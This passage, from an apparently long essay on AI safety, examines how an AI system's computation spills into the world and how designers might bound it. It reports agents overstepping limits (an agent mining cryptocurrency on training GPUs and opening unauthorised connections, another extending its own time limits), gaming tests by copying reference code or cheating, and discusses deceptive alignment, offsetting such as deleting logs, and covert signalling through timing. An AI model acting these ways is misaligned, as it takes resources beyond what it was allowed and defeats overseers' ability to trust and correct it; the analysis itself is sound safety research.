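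Suppose compute has a price of $10^{-6}$ a unit and the oracle has used all 256 of its units. It calculates that it should go on to 1,024, because the other 768 units would reduce its error by 0.0029 and cost 0.0008, for a net gain of about 0.0021. It therefore sends a request for another chip to the scheduler, the program that shares out the accelerators.

The request is meant only to give the oracle more time to think about its question, but it also has effects outside the machine. Another program receives the message and acts on it, which may displace someone else's job. If that does 0.01 units of harm, the request does nearly five times as much harm as good. It would be natural to list the request among the computations in a metalevel decision process, because its benefit is a better belief, but the model would then wrongly assume that it had no external effects.

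A request for more compute also carries information. If the oracle can ask for any whole number of units from 1 to 1,024, the number alone can carry ten bits, twice the five-bit limit in the earlier example. The list $L$ of permitted answers doesn't cover the request, because nobody regards the request as an answer.

A system can use much of its compute without requesting it. An oracle that thinks for longer delays the next job, and a language model takes up more of the accelerator's memory with every token. The effect on other users may be the same as if the system had requested a second chip, but a request gives somebody a chance to refuse. Finding out whether systems have also taken compute that nobody offered them requires observing what they do, because a formula that penalizes compute use can't show whether this has happened.

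Requests for compute also matter to Cohen and Hutter's argument. A system that has asked for a chip and received one has seen its choice change something outside the computation during the computation. Model N can fit this if the chip always arrives, by treating the request as one more instruction that returns memory. This is harder if the result depends on the time of day or on how persuasively the system words its request to a human administrator.

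### Training language models to stop

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the value of computation to models that reason in text before answering. They score a chain of reasoning $z$ for a question $x$ with correct answer $y$ as

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $l(z)$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens and $\gamma$ is the price of a token. The first two terms measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the model has the reasoning in front of it. They set $\gamma$ at 0.1. On this formula, ten extra tokens pay for themselves only if they make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely.

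For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers discarded those that scored below that question's average and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this for five rounds, on science, common-sense, arithmetic and logic questions. They compared the results with few-shot prompting, which shows the model worked examples, and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning regardless of length.

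| Model | Method | Accuracy | Length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Few-shot prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | With a price on tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Few-shot prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | With a price on tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The models wrote 23 and 32 per cent fewer tokens than with STaR. The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margins of error, so it is safe to conclude only that the shorter reasoning did not reduce accuracy. The models also learned something about when to think. With a penalty on tokens, the smaller model wrote up to 50 per cent less on questions it could already answer without reasoning than on the others.

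These were small models and short chains of thought. De Sabbata and colleagues note that large reasoning models typically learn from rewards for the final outcome. They also note that existing methods tend to lengthen or shorten the reasoning on all questions alike, or make the user set a budget beforehand. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize the use of tokens, so training favours any amount of reasoning that improves accuracy, up to whatever limit the developers impose.

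The measurements that Yang and Armour published in 2026 suggest that more recent models still sometimes think when it isn't worth the energy. In eight comparisons, switching on the thinking mode lowered the score, so thinking would have had a negative value even if it had used no energy. Those scores are averages over whole benchmarks, though, and thinking may still have been worth the energy on the harder questions.

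Tokens are also an imperfect unit for charging for thinking. Tokens late in a very long output use more energy than early ones, so a flat charge per token is too low when a model thinks longest. A flat charge also treats a token discarded when the run ends the same as one that the system saves in a notes file.

This method penalizes token use only during training, which shapes how long the model reasons afterwards. If the servers are crowded one afternoon and each second of delay does more harm than usual, the model still reasons at the length it learned. To respond to the crowding, it would need current information about outside conditions, which would also show it more about how its computation affects other people.

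### AIXI inside its own world

Metareasoning usually includes a penalty for thinking but leaves out its effects on the world. Theorists have tried to place the ideal agent AIXI inside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the most direct attempt joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI looks for programs that explain what it observes, and treats its own actions as coming from outside those programs. Joint AIXI looks for programs that explain the whole history of actions and observations, so its actions are events in the world like any others.

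Researchers had mostly assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail, even in a trivial environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct rewards tends to zero. No computer program could generate that sequence, and the agent might never choose it, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice.

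They also prove a positive result for a modified version. The universal distribution behind AIXI leaves some probability unassigned because an interaction may end. If that probability is divided among the possible next observations, the model eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

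Wyeth and Hutter have a higher opinion of reflective AIXI, an earlier design by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AIXI is too complex to appear in any of the worlds it considers possible. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem by giving the agent and its candidate worlds access to the same oracle (here a mathematical device, unrelated to the question-answering machine). The agent can then be part of the world it is trying to predict. A known procedure approximates this agent more closely the longer the procedure runs.

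These models include the agent's actions in the world but not the computation that produces them, so they have no equivalent of the chess player's clock. Wyeth and Hutter see a serious limitation in reflective AIXI because it is "still a computationally unbounded model of intelligence". An agent with unlimited computation never has to choose between acting now and thinking for another second, and it has no use for a second chip. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an open question how such a model would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself better at thinking.

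## When does a system compute in a certain way because of the outside effects?

A long run makes the oracle's fan louder, and an operator who hears it may hesitate to restart the pump. But the oracle ran longer in order to make noise only if the noise was part of the reason the run was long. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes (2021) turned this idea into a definition and asked which training methods would produce a system that meets it.

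### The sealed bunker

According to Byrnes, each step of a running algorithm has two chains of consequences. One stays inside the algorithm, as when a step adds two numbers and a later step uses the sum. Byrnes calls these within-universe consequences. They would follow for the same reasons if the algorithm ran in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, under homomorphic encryption (a technique for computing on data without decrypting it). The other chain passes through the outside world, and he calls its consequences fourth-wall-breaking, as when an actor addresses the audience. The transistors on a chip also affect each other physically, but that is how the algorithm runs, so these effects don't count as fourth-wall-breaking.

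Every step has consequences of both kinds, as a commenter pointed out, so Byrnes classifies processing by why it happens. Processing is within-universe if no operation is made more likely by its anticipated consequences outside. The system doesn't have to predict anything for a consequence to count as anticipated. His example is a robot that repeats whatever has earned it a reward. It moves an arm at random, gets a reward, and then makes the same movement more often. The later movements happen partly because of what the first one did in the world, so this is fourth-wall-breaking processing. If the robot is simulated, the same algorithm is within-universe processing, because the arm and the reward are both parts of the program.

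Suppose the oracle takes 40 seconds to answer a question because the question is hard. It would have learned to do the same if its whole training had taken place in the bunker. Now suppose it takes 40 seconds because slow answers led earlier operators to leave the pump alone, and its training rewarded that outcome. In this case, the oracle is slow because of the effect its delays had on those operators. Moving the trained oracle into the bunker wouldn't reveal the difference, since a trained habit can continue where it no longer has any effect. To tell the two cases apart, one has to ask what the oracle would have learned if the outside effects had been absent throughout training.

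### What the system would have to know

Byrnes had approached the problem from another direction in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post from 2019. He proposed an oracle whose model of the world contains no "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that somebody was running an AI project on that very machine, but it would never conclude that the project was itself. In the discussion below the post, he named two things that such a system would need before it could use its computations to affect the world:

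- knowledge of its own internal steps, such as the fact that it has written a 1 into a certain register;
- knowledge of what those steps cause outside, such as the fact that programmers see the 1 and change what they do.

A system with information about both its own computation and the outside world can learn how its internal decisions affect that world. An oracle with information only about its own computation might know that it has been thinking for 40 seconds but not that anyone is waiting. If it had information only about the outside world, it might know that operators distrust slow machines without knowing that it is slow.

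Byrnes wanted to prevent the first kind of knowledge, which he saw as a problem of hardware and software design. A commenter suggested preventing the second by keeping all information about the system out of its data, but he had little hope of doing this well. His former employer had removed personal details from customer records to the legal standard, and later found it could still narrow a record down to about three people on average. Another commenter doubted that anyone knew how to prevent the first kind either. Predicting the world is often easier for a system that knows it affects the world, so a good predictor might learn this by itself. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples might be aware of itself after all.

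By 2021 he thought "self-awareness" had been the wrong thing to worry about. Suppose engineers record a predictor's internal activity at each moment and add that record to what it has to predict at the next moment. The predictor may learn a good deal about its own activity without ever changing that activity to make the next prediction easier, in which case its processing is still within-universe.

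Current language models have at least some of both kinds of knowledge. Their training text contains plenty about impatient users and crowded data centres. If the surrounding software shows a model the time or a count of the tokens it has used, the model also has some information about its own run.

The two conditions describe a system that works out for itself how to use its side effects. A commenter on the 2019 post objected that a process can acquire resources without knowing how to do this, and gave evolution as the example. Evolution has no model of itself, yet over time it has filled more of the world with things that evolve. If selection can do this without such a model, the procedure that trains an AI system might too, so it matters what that procedure selects for.

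### Backpropagation and trial and error

A computer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. It can do this by trial and error, changing some weights, running the network again and keeping the change if the loss has fallen. Numerical differentiation is more systematic. The computer changes each weight slightly in turn and measures how the loss responds, which takes 1,000,001 runs for a million weights. Backpropagation gets the same information from one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, because the computer differentiates the program's equations instead of measuring the effect of each change.

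Byrnes argues that backpropagation is also safer, because its equations describe only the program that the engineers intended. Memory chips can have a fault called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of cells flips bits in a neighbouring row. If running a network happened to flip bits in the stored loss and lower it, trial and error would count the false reading as an improvement, whereas backpropagation's equations have no term for the bit flips.

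A network with a single weight, $w$, is enough to show the difference. Suppose the intended loss is

$$f(w) = (w - 3)^2$$

so that the best weight is 3. But whenever $w$ is above 5, running the network corrupts the memory and leaves a 0 where the loss should be. Let $F(w)$ be the loss that the computer actually records.

- Trial and error starts at 4.9, where the recorded loss is 3.61, and tries 5.1, where it is 0. It keeps the change, and no later change can beat a loss of 0.
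- Numerical differentiation at $w = 5$ records a loss of 4, then a loss of 0 at 5.00001. It calculates a slope of −400,000, which sends the weight far into the faulty region.
- Backpropagation at 5.1 uses the slope of $f$, which is 2 × (5.1 − 3) = 4.2. With a step size of 0.1, the next weight is 5.1 − 0.42 = 4.68, and the fault disappears.

So if training by backpropagation happens to trigger a useful hardware fault, it is as likely to lose the fault as to keep it. Byrnes accepts that the fault might also corrupt the calculation of the slope, so the protection isn't complete. But he argues that the training wouldn't then search for more reliable ways to corrupt that calculation, as trial and error would.

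He also recommends training on answers that are already settled. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of text that people had already written, so its predictions couldn't change the right answer. A system trained to predict tomorrow's share prices could sometimes lower its error by influencing those prices.

Even backpropagation gives no protection if side effects get into the training data, as another example in the same post shows. Engineers secretly watch an algorithm's internal predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise and do nothing when it predicts a fall. If prices would otherwise rise half the time and the purchases increase this to 90 per cent, the algorithm's predictions of a rise come true nine times in ten and its predictions of a fall only five times in ten, so it gradually stops predicting falls. The training differentiates only the intended program,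 but the price data include the effects of purchases that the engineers made because they could see the algorithm's internal predictions.

This algorithm has neither kind of knowledge from the 2019 list. It doesn't know that it makes predictions or that anyone is watching. Yet it has come to think in a certain way because of the effects its thoughts had outside it. Byrnes suggests that the engineers stop looking, stop acting on what they see, or tell the algorithm what they did so that it can learn the true cause of the rises.

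### Circuits that used whatever was there

Two experiments in hardware evolution searched for designs by trial and error, using scores that came from a physical device. Both used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs, then mixes and randomly alters the better ones to make the next generation.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells a computer can rewire by changing bits in the chip's memory. The search was limited to 100 cells in one corner of the chip, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while even the 10 kHz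 tone takes a tenth of a millisecond to repeat.

The population had 50 circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program hold more and more cells at a constant value, as long as the circuit's behaviour didn't get worse. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output. The output of one cell wasn't connected to anything, but holding it constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson guessed that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which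 appears in a circuit diagram.

The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had been exposed to, but it began to make errors when Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

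In the second experiment, the outside effects came from other machines. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Early trials that rewarded only oscillation made no progress, because ten transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance. Layzell therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

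Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they had become radio receivers, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that scoring took. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope used to measure them, and failed without it.

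Neither the circuits nor the genetic algorithm had any foresight. The receivers survived because selection depended on a reading from a physical voltmeter, and radio signals in the room raised that reading. The search therefore selected these circuits partly for effects that nobody had designed. This is the kind of explanation that Byrnes's definition requires, although no agent here understood it.

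Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation would be very unlikely to produce such a receiver, because its programmer decides in advance which influences exist. When they simulated one of the working oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, it failed to oscillate. Backpropagation has a similar limit, since it can follow only the influences in the program's equations. This limit is useful to someone who wants a system to ignore its own radio noise, though it is a drawback for an engineer who wants an efficient circuit.

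The comparison with AI systems is also limited, because Thompson's search could rewire the chip itself and use its transistors in ways that digital designers avoid. Training a language model changes numbers in memory, on hardware whose makers have worked hard to suppress the physical effects such uses rely on. That hardware still has a clock, though, and usually has other users.

### Aims that nobody rewarded

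Byrnes expects a predictor to stay within its universe because it would gain nothing by doing otherwise. If a system that ignores its outside effects wouldn't score better by considering them slightly, training won't reinforce that change. In the comments on the 2021 post, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a system might develop goals about the outside world even without such a reward.

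Hubinger is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model has an aim of its own and performs well in training so that it can pursue that aim later. Nearly any aim would lead to the same good performance. The deception needs no physical side effects, because it helps the model during training entirely through the intended output. Hubinger expects such models mainly because he thinks they may be simple. Gradient descent may tend to find simple settings of the weights among those that do well in training, and these might include a model with a simple aim and a general ability to plan.

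Byrnes had only a low-confidence hunch that training a predictor would produce purely within-universe processing. He was much more confident that such a model would be safe, because each of the billions of instructions it runs would happen for reasons unconnected with the outside world. It wouldn't take processing resources or interfere with somebody reaching for the off switch, except by accident. On this definition, a model that deceives people to cause later effects in the world isn't within-universe, even if it does so only through its screen.

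Hubinger therefore objects to the first claim. Simplicity can explain why training produced a model's weights even if the model's own reasoning is full of plans for the outside world. Byrnes agreed that one weight can have both kinds of explanation, but doubted that simplicity favours planners here. A robot that makes goods in a factory has to plan in the real world anyway, to replace materials and deal with suppliers, so the simplest successful robot might well apply its planning to some odd aim. But a predictor can do its job without planning any real actions, and one that couldn't plan them should be simpler and just as accurate.

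Byrnes then acknowledged that planning might be a by-product of abilities that a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Hubinger said that this was basically his objection. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement, and Byrnes said he was not very certain.

If Hubinger is right, heat and delay aren't necessarily the most likely ways for a system to pursue an outward aim. Suppose the oracle in the pump example aims to keep the pump off. Answering "no" lowers the chance of a restart far more than delaying a "yes" does. Delay becomes attractive when somebody checks the answers, for instance against known ones, but nobody checks their timing.

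### Reasoning models that learn from outcomes

The existing text that a reasoning model first learns from is the settled kind of data that Byrnes recommends. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely. The basic method, REINFORCE, estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ from

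$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $z$ is everything the model writes, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes this, and $R$ is the score.

Backpropagation computes the second factor on the right, the direction that makes the text $z$ more likely. The score $R$ comes from outside as a plain number, and the computer doesn't differentiate whatever produced it. If a hardware fault, a crowded server or a lenient test raised $R$, training still makes $z$ more likely. The protection that Byrnes describes therefore covers the model's own arithmetic but not the score. A reasoning model trained this way learns by trial and error as well as by backpropagation.

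Suppose a model writes a program, and a time limit covers both its thinking and the tests that follow. It can reach the same program by a short or a long chain of reasoning. The tests finish in time in 90 per cent of attempts after the short chain and 70 per cent after the long one. If the model uses each equally often, the average score is 0.8. Reinforcement learning methods commonly subtract this average from each score, so short chains get +0.1 on average and long chains get −0.1. The model therefore learns to think briefly, even if it doesn't know there is a time limit. Both chains lead to the same program, so the whole difference in score comes from elapsed time, which is a physical effect of thinking.

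One could test for such an influence by training two copies of a model on the same problems, counting thinking toward the time limit for only one of them, and then comparing how long each thinks when neither is timed.

How far this goes depends on which effects can change the score. If a program only compares the final number in a maths answer with a stored solution, two chains of reasoning that end in the same number score the same, however much heat the chip gave off producing them. A model trained this way is like the simulated robot, while a model that runs commands on real computers is more like the robot with a real arm. In both cases training selects among texts, so the chip's radio noise would matter only if some texts consistently produced different noise from others and that noise improved the score. Thompson's search could change the wiring directly, but reinforcement learning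 would have to find such an effect through the choice of words.

Outcome training also weakens Byrnes's reply to Hubinger. A pure predictor may not need to plan real actions, but an agent that repairs software over dozens of steps does. Such an agent resembles the factory robot, for which Byrnes himself found the argument from simplicity very plausible.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides some evidence about how much depends on the score. It measured how often two models, which had learned their rules of conduct in different ways, cheated on coding problems whose tests conflict with the task. After reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded cheating, the models cheated on 52 and 13 per cent of the problems in one benchmark. After ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the figures were 0.5 and 6.4 per cent. On a second benchmark, both models cheated less after ordinary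 training than before it. So learning from outcomes didn't produce much cheating by itself, although it did produce some in one model. The habit of cheating also carried over to problems where the models had no tools, much as a trained oracle might go on waiting 40 seconds in the bunker. But these experiments measured cheating on tests, and an effect such as delay would be harder to notice in a score.

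### What agents have done with time and compute

Developers have reported agents that used machines in ways nobody asked for. The company Sakana AI published an early report in 2024. Its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, sometimes tried to give an experiment more time than the developers had allowed. It did this by changing code, which was its ordinary work, and the goal of finishing the experiment is enough to explain why.

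*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more surprising case, from a joint team at Alibaba that trained a software agent called ROME. One morning, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. It also found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

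According to the report, the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, although mining was neither part of any task nor needed for one. In the same period, it opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the company's network. In response, the team built training examples with hidden security traps, along with model solutions that avoided them.

The mining came from ordinary tool use. The agent wrote commands, a computer carried them out, and the mining program used the processors' time. If the agent had thought the same thoughts without tools, it would have mined nothing. The agent's own reasoning also used power and time, but nothing in the report suggests that it reasoned longer or differently to produce those effects.

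The team's logs are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but they don't establish why. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they served some further goal, though the report doesn't identify one. ROME trained with a refinement of REINFORCE, which would have made mining more common if mining had gone along with higher scores. But the scores were for completing software tasks, and mining coins has no obvious way of raising them. The episode also doesn't fit the argument that agents seek compute to think better, because the mining took processors away from the agent's own training. The agent may have been imitating something in its training text, or it may have picked up an aim that nobody rewarded, as Hubinger feared. The team doesn't say how many episodes there were or how much processor time they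 used, and doesn't quote what the agent wrote before it began mining.

The reason is much clearer in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes another coding agent. During training, the agent found ways to obtain the reference source code for its tasks instead of working out solutions, and the developers had to restrict its access. The copying again came from ordinary tool use. A copy of the reference code is likely to pass the tests, so the score rewards copying directly. Copying also spared the agent most of the thinking the task was meant to require, so a developer who watched only for excessive compute use would probably have missed it.

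## Which effects of thinking should a boundary govern?

A boundary has to cover more than one kind of effect. A limit on compute would not have stopped a coding agent from copying its answers. Checking only the answers would let a system use every chip it could reach before responding, and would not have stopped a coding agent from mining cryptocurrency. But a boundary can't forbid every effect, because any run uses power, takes time and changes memory.

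### Information and size

Two tests can help decide which effects matter. An effect meets the information test if it carries information about the thinking to something that responds to that information, such as a person, a scheduler or a later run. It meets the size test if it is large or lasting, whatever information it carries. The boundary should cover any effect that meets either test.

Suppose the oracle always runs for the full 60 seconds at 700 watts. Each run gives off 42,000 joules whatever the question was, so nobody can learn anything about the thinking from the heat. Heat of this kind matters only on the size test. Ten thousand such chips running around the clock draw seven megawatts, and somebody has to supply that power and remove the heat.

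Small differences in timing matter only under the information test. An answer that takes a hundredth of a second longer uses almost the same energy, but anyone with a good enough clock can detect the difference.

Saved notes differ in how much storage they use and whether they convey information. A small note can change an answer if the next run reads it, even if the server then deletes it. An encrypted archive whose key nobody has may fill a disk for years without conveying information to anyone. Requests for compute also differ in the resources they use and the information they convey. A system that requests a thousand chips before every question reveals nothing about the question, but it takes a lot of compute from other users. A request whose size depends on the question conveys information to whoever reads it, even if the scheduler refuses it.

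The information test depends on who can respond to a record, and that can change. A log that nobody reads this year may become training data next year. Designers therefore have to ask who could respond to a record at any time while it exists.

### Putting a price on the effects

Designers could include a penalty for every effect in the agent's own objective. The best argument for this is that the agent often knows better than they do which questions need a long run. Suppose a right answer is worth one point and each joule subtracts a ten-millionth of a point. Running for 60 seconds instead of 2 uses another 40,600 joules, which subtracts 0.004 points. If the extra time raises the chance of a right answer from 90.0 to 90.1 per cent, the agent stops after 2 seconds. On a harder question, where the chance would rise from 60 to 95 per cent, it keeps going, so no single time limit would suit both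 questions.

Penalizing the oracle for the energy it uses works because it can't undo that use. Penalizing the consequences of a run is riskier, because an agent may be able to reduce its penalty by reversing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) demonstrates this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. Its penalty measures how far the world differs from one in which it did nothing and the vase broke. After collecting the reward, the agent therefore breaks the vase to reduce its penalty.

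According to *Low impact agency* (2023), an agent measured against a baseline in which it never acted has an incentive to reverse its earlier actions as far as possible, regardless of any harm the reversal does. Researchers call this offsetting. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual deaths at the number there would have been without the cure.

The oracle would have similar options. If its objective penalised any change in the building's total electricity use, it could offset a 40-second run by switching off another 700-watt machine for 40 seconds. If the penalty covered traces of the run, it could delete the line in the server's log. If the penalty covered whatever the operator learned from the wait, the oracle would have a reason to mislead her about why she had waited.

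Some offsetting is useful, though. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. An alternative, the stepwise baseline, compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reports that this removes every incentive to offset. The agent then leaves the rescued vase alone but has no incentive to go back and close the door.

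*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests allowing offsetting and relying on the task's reward to protect the effects that belong to the task. This works for the vase and the door, but not for the oracle's log. Writing a log line isn't part of answering a question about a pump, so deleting the line would be treated like closing the door. The designers would have to protect the log separately, along with every other record they wanted to keep.

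Penalties have a further drawback when the effect is information. To penalize the oracle for what people learn from its timing, designers have to give it some account of what people learn. That account is half of what Byrnes thought a system would need to influence anyone through its computations. Penalizing processor time requires only a counter, but the agent might move its work to a machine that the counter doesn't cover. A commenter on *High impact from low impact* joked about an AI that wants to keep its impact low until an asteroid strikes. It runs a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, and sells only to people who won't want their money back before the asteroid hits.

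### Forbidding effects, or leaving the agent indifferent to them

Rules that forbid whole classes of effect are easier to check. For the yes/no oracle, they might require that every answer appear at the sixtieth second, that no file survive the run, and that no message except the answer leave the machine. An inspector can understand these rules without knowing what the oracle values. The rules remove both the 12.5 bits of timing information and the notes file, and the oracle can still answer questions about pumps.

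Besides causing longer waits, rules treat harmless members of a class like harmful ones, so a ban on stored data would rule out a cache that only saves electricity. Rules also can't forbid the heat that computation produces. An agent looking for a way around the rules will tend to find the nearest thing they don't cover. For example, an oracle that can't save a note might leave the same information in the order of its temporary files.

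The third position is to leave the agent indifferent to its side effects and let designers limit them from outside. An indifferent oracle has no reason to send signals by its timing, hide its log or switch off other machines. It doesn't have to know that the operator or the log exists. The people who run the data centre know about the queue and the power bill and can set the limits accordingly.

An indifferent oracle will still use whatever the outside limits allow. With a limit of 60 seconds, it takes all 60 to gain a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, and with a limit of 2 seconds, it gets the harder question right only 60 per cent of the time. The designers also have to be right that it is indifferent. Training on outcomes can unintentionally reward a system for its delays, and then only the outside limits constrain it.

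A penalty suits processor time and energy use on the oracle's own chip because, if the agent can't hand work to other machines, it can reduce the penalty only by computing less. Prohibition suits channels that the task doesn't need, such as private notes. Indifference is the safest attitude for the agent to have towards anything an observer might read, because an agent that tries to minimise what people learn from it has a motive to conceal things.

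### Bounding the effort as well as the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of principles of corrigibility is a well-known attempt to build such limits into a system. A corrigible system accepts correction from its operators. The list is part of a novel in which a fictional civilisation works out how it would build a limited AI in an emergency.

One principle is that an AI's task and every subtask should be bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort. For example, the AI looks for ten members of a category instead of all of them, and thinks about a problem until it has a solution or five minutes have passed. A related principle is that it should stop at an adequate solution and never search for the best one.

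Specifying a bounded result isn't enough to limit what an agent does because, as Bostrom argued, a machine that is never quite sure it has succeeded can always do more to improve the odds. *Task goal* applies this argument to a magic broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Its cameras or memory might be faulty, so another bucket always makes a full cauldron slightly more probable, and the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

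The proposed repair is to accept any plan that has at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. This removes the endless series of better plans that take more and more effort. *Task goal* acknowledges that flooding the workshop would still be an acceptable plan, because nothing yet forbids excess effort. One part of the AI might also have an unlimited aim of its own, such as making its memory as efficient as possible.

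The same gap appears if the oracle needs only a 90 per cent chance of being right. It can meet that requirement whether it stops after 2 seconds or runs for 60, so the oracle needs a separate limit on effort, or an instruction to stop as soon as it reaches 90 per cent.

That instruction saves energy, but when the oracle stops now shows how hard the question was. Holding the answer until the sixtieth second hides this from the operator, but not from somebody with a power meter. To hide it from the meter as well, the chip has to keep working until then, even after it has found the answer. If the average question takes 20 seconds, this padding adds 28,000 joules per question and triples the energy use. The information test and the size test can therefore require opposite designs, and designers have to decide whether anyone is likely to be reading the meter.

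Yudkowsky's list also includes low impact, meaning few effects beyond those that come with any ordinary way of doing the task. He thinks this is much easier to name than to define. An AI told to reduce its impact as far as possible might try to freeze the universe, or make sure that a patient dies after it has cured her cancer. He suggests that a separate component, with no part in making plans, should check whether a plan has long-range effects and answer only yes or no. The planner then can't use the checker's knowledge of side effects to exploit them. Arbital proposes a similar fallback, in which a measure of impact identifies effects for the operators to ask about but doesn't guide the AI's choices.

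### Replies to the list

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky challenged readers to write a better list before he published his own. Paul Christiano doubted that the exercise was useful. He thought a list of properties was at the wrong level of abstraction, and that people should study how a system's design or training makes it corrigible.

Christiano's central idea was that an AI can earn a good rating either by keeping its overseers informed or by deceiving them so thoroughly that they notice nothing. Half-hearted deception scores worse than either because the overseers catch it. In one of his examples, an AI notices that people are inspecting its internal activity and chooses thoughts that will look good to them. If it also tries to hide that it is doing this and fails, its rating falls, but if it succeeds, it gets the best rating of all. Penalizing a system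 for what observers learn from its computation could push it towards this kind of successful deception. Other readers asked whether the two kinds of behaviour stay separate in complicated situations, and Christiano agreed that he couldn't define the separation formally.

Jan Kulveit replied with fifteen principles, one of which would penalize effort by reducing the agent's utility for every bit that flips in the system. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) explains that the agent would then have to weigh the benefit of more intelligence against the penalty for reasoning. The penalty could start very small but increase quickly.

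We can see what the steepness adds by returning to the agent whose chance of error after $n$ units of compute is $1/n$. If $n$ units cost $kn^2$ instead of $kn$, doubling from $n$ to $2n$ is worthwhile when

$$\frac{1}{2n} > k(2n)^2 - kn^2 = 3kn^2$$

| Price of the first unit, $k$ | Agent stops at, with a flat charge | Agent stops at, with a steepening charge |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,024 units | 64 units |
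| $10^{-12}$ | 1,048,576 units | 8,192 units |

When the penalty on compute falls by a factor of a million, the agent with the flat penalty uses 1,024 times as much compute, and the agent with the steepening penalty uses 128 times as much. So a steepening penalty gives some protection if designers set it far too low.

A commenter objected that the penalty might also make the system worse at handling new situations. Looking up answers in a table is the fastest way to handle familiar questions, but it is useless for unfamiliar ones. The most general method is to simulate whatever produces the questions, which takes enormous amounts of computation, so a penalty on computation pushes the system towards the table. That may be acceptable for an oracle that answers routine questions about pumps, but not for one that people consult on new questions.

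John Wentworth lists requirements for a system, including that it use no more computation than its task needs and that it confine its impact, reasoning and optimisation to a local region that excludes its users and its own hardware. He points out that the limits on impact and reasoning conflict, because a system can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without reasoning about what lies outside. He would choose problems where the conflict doesn't arise, and have the system stop with an informative error when it does.

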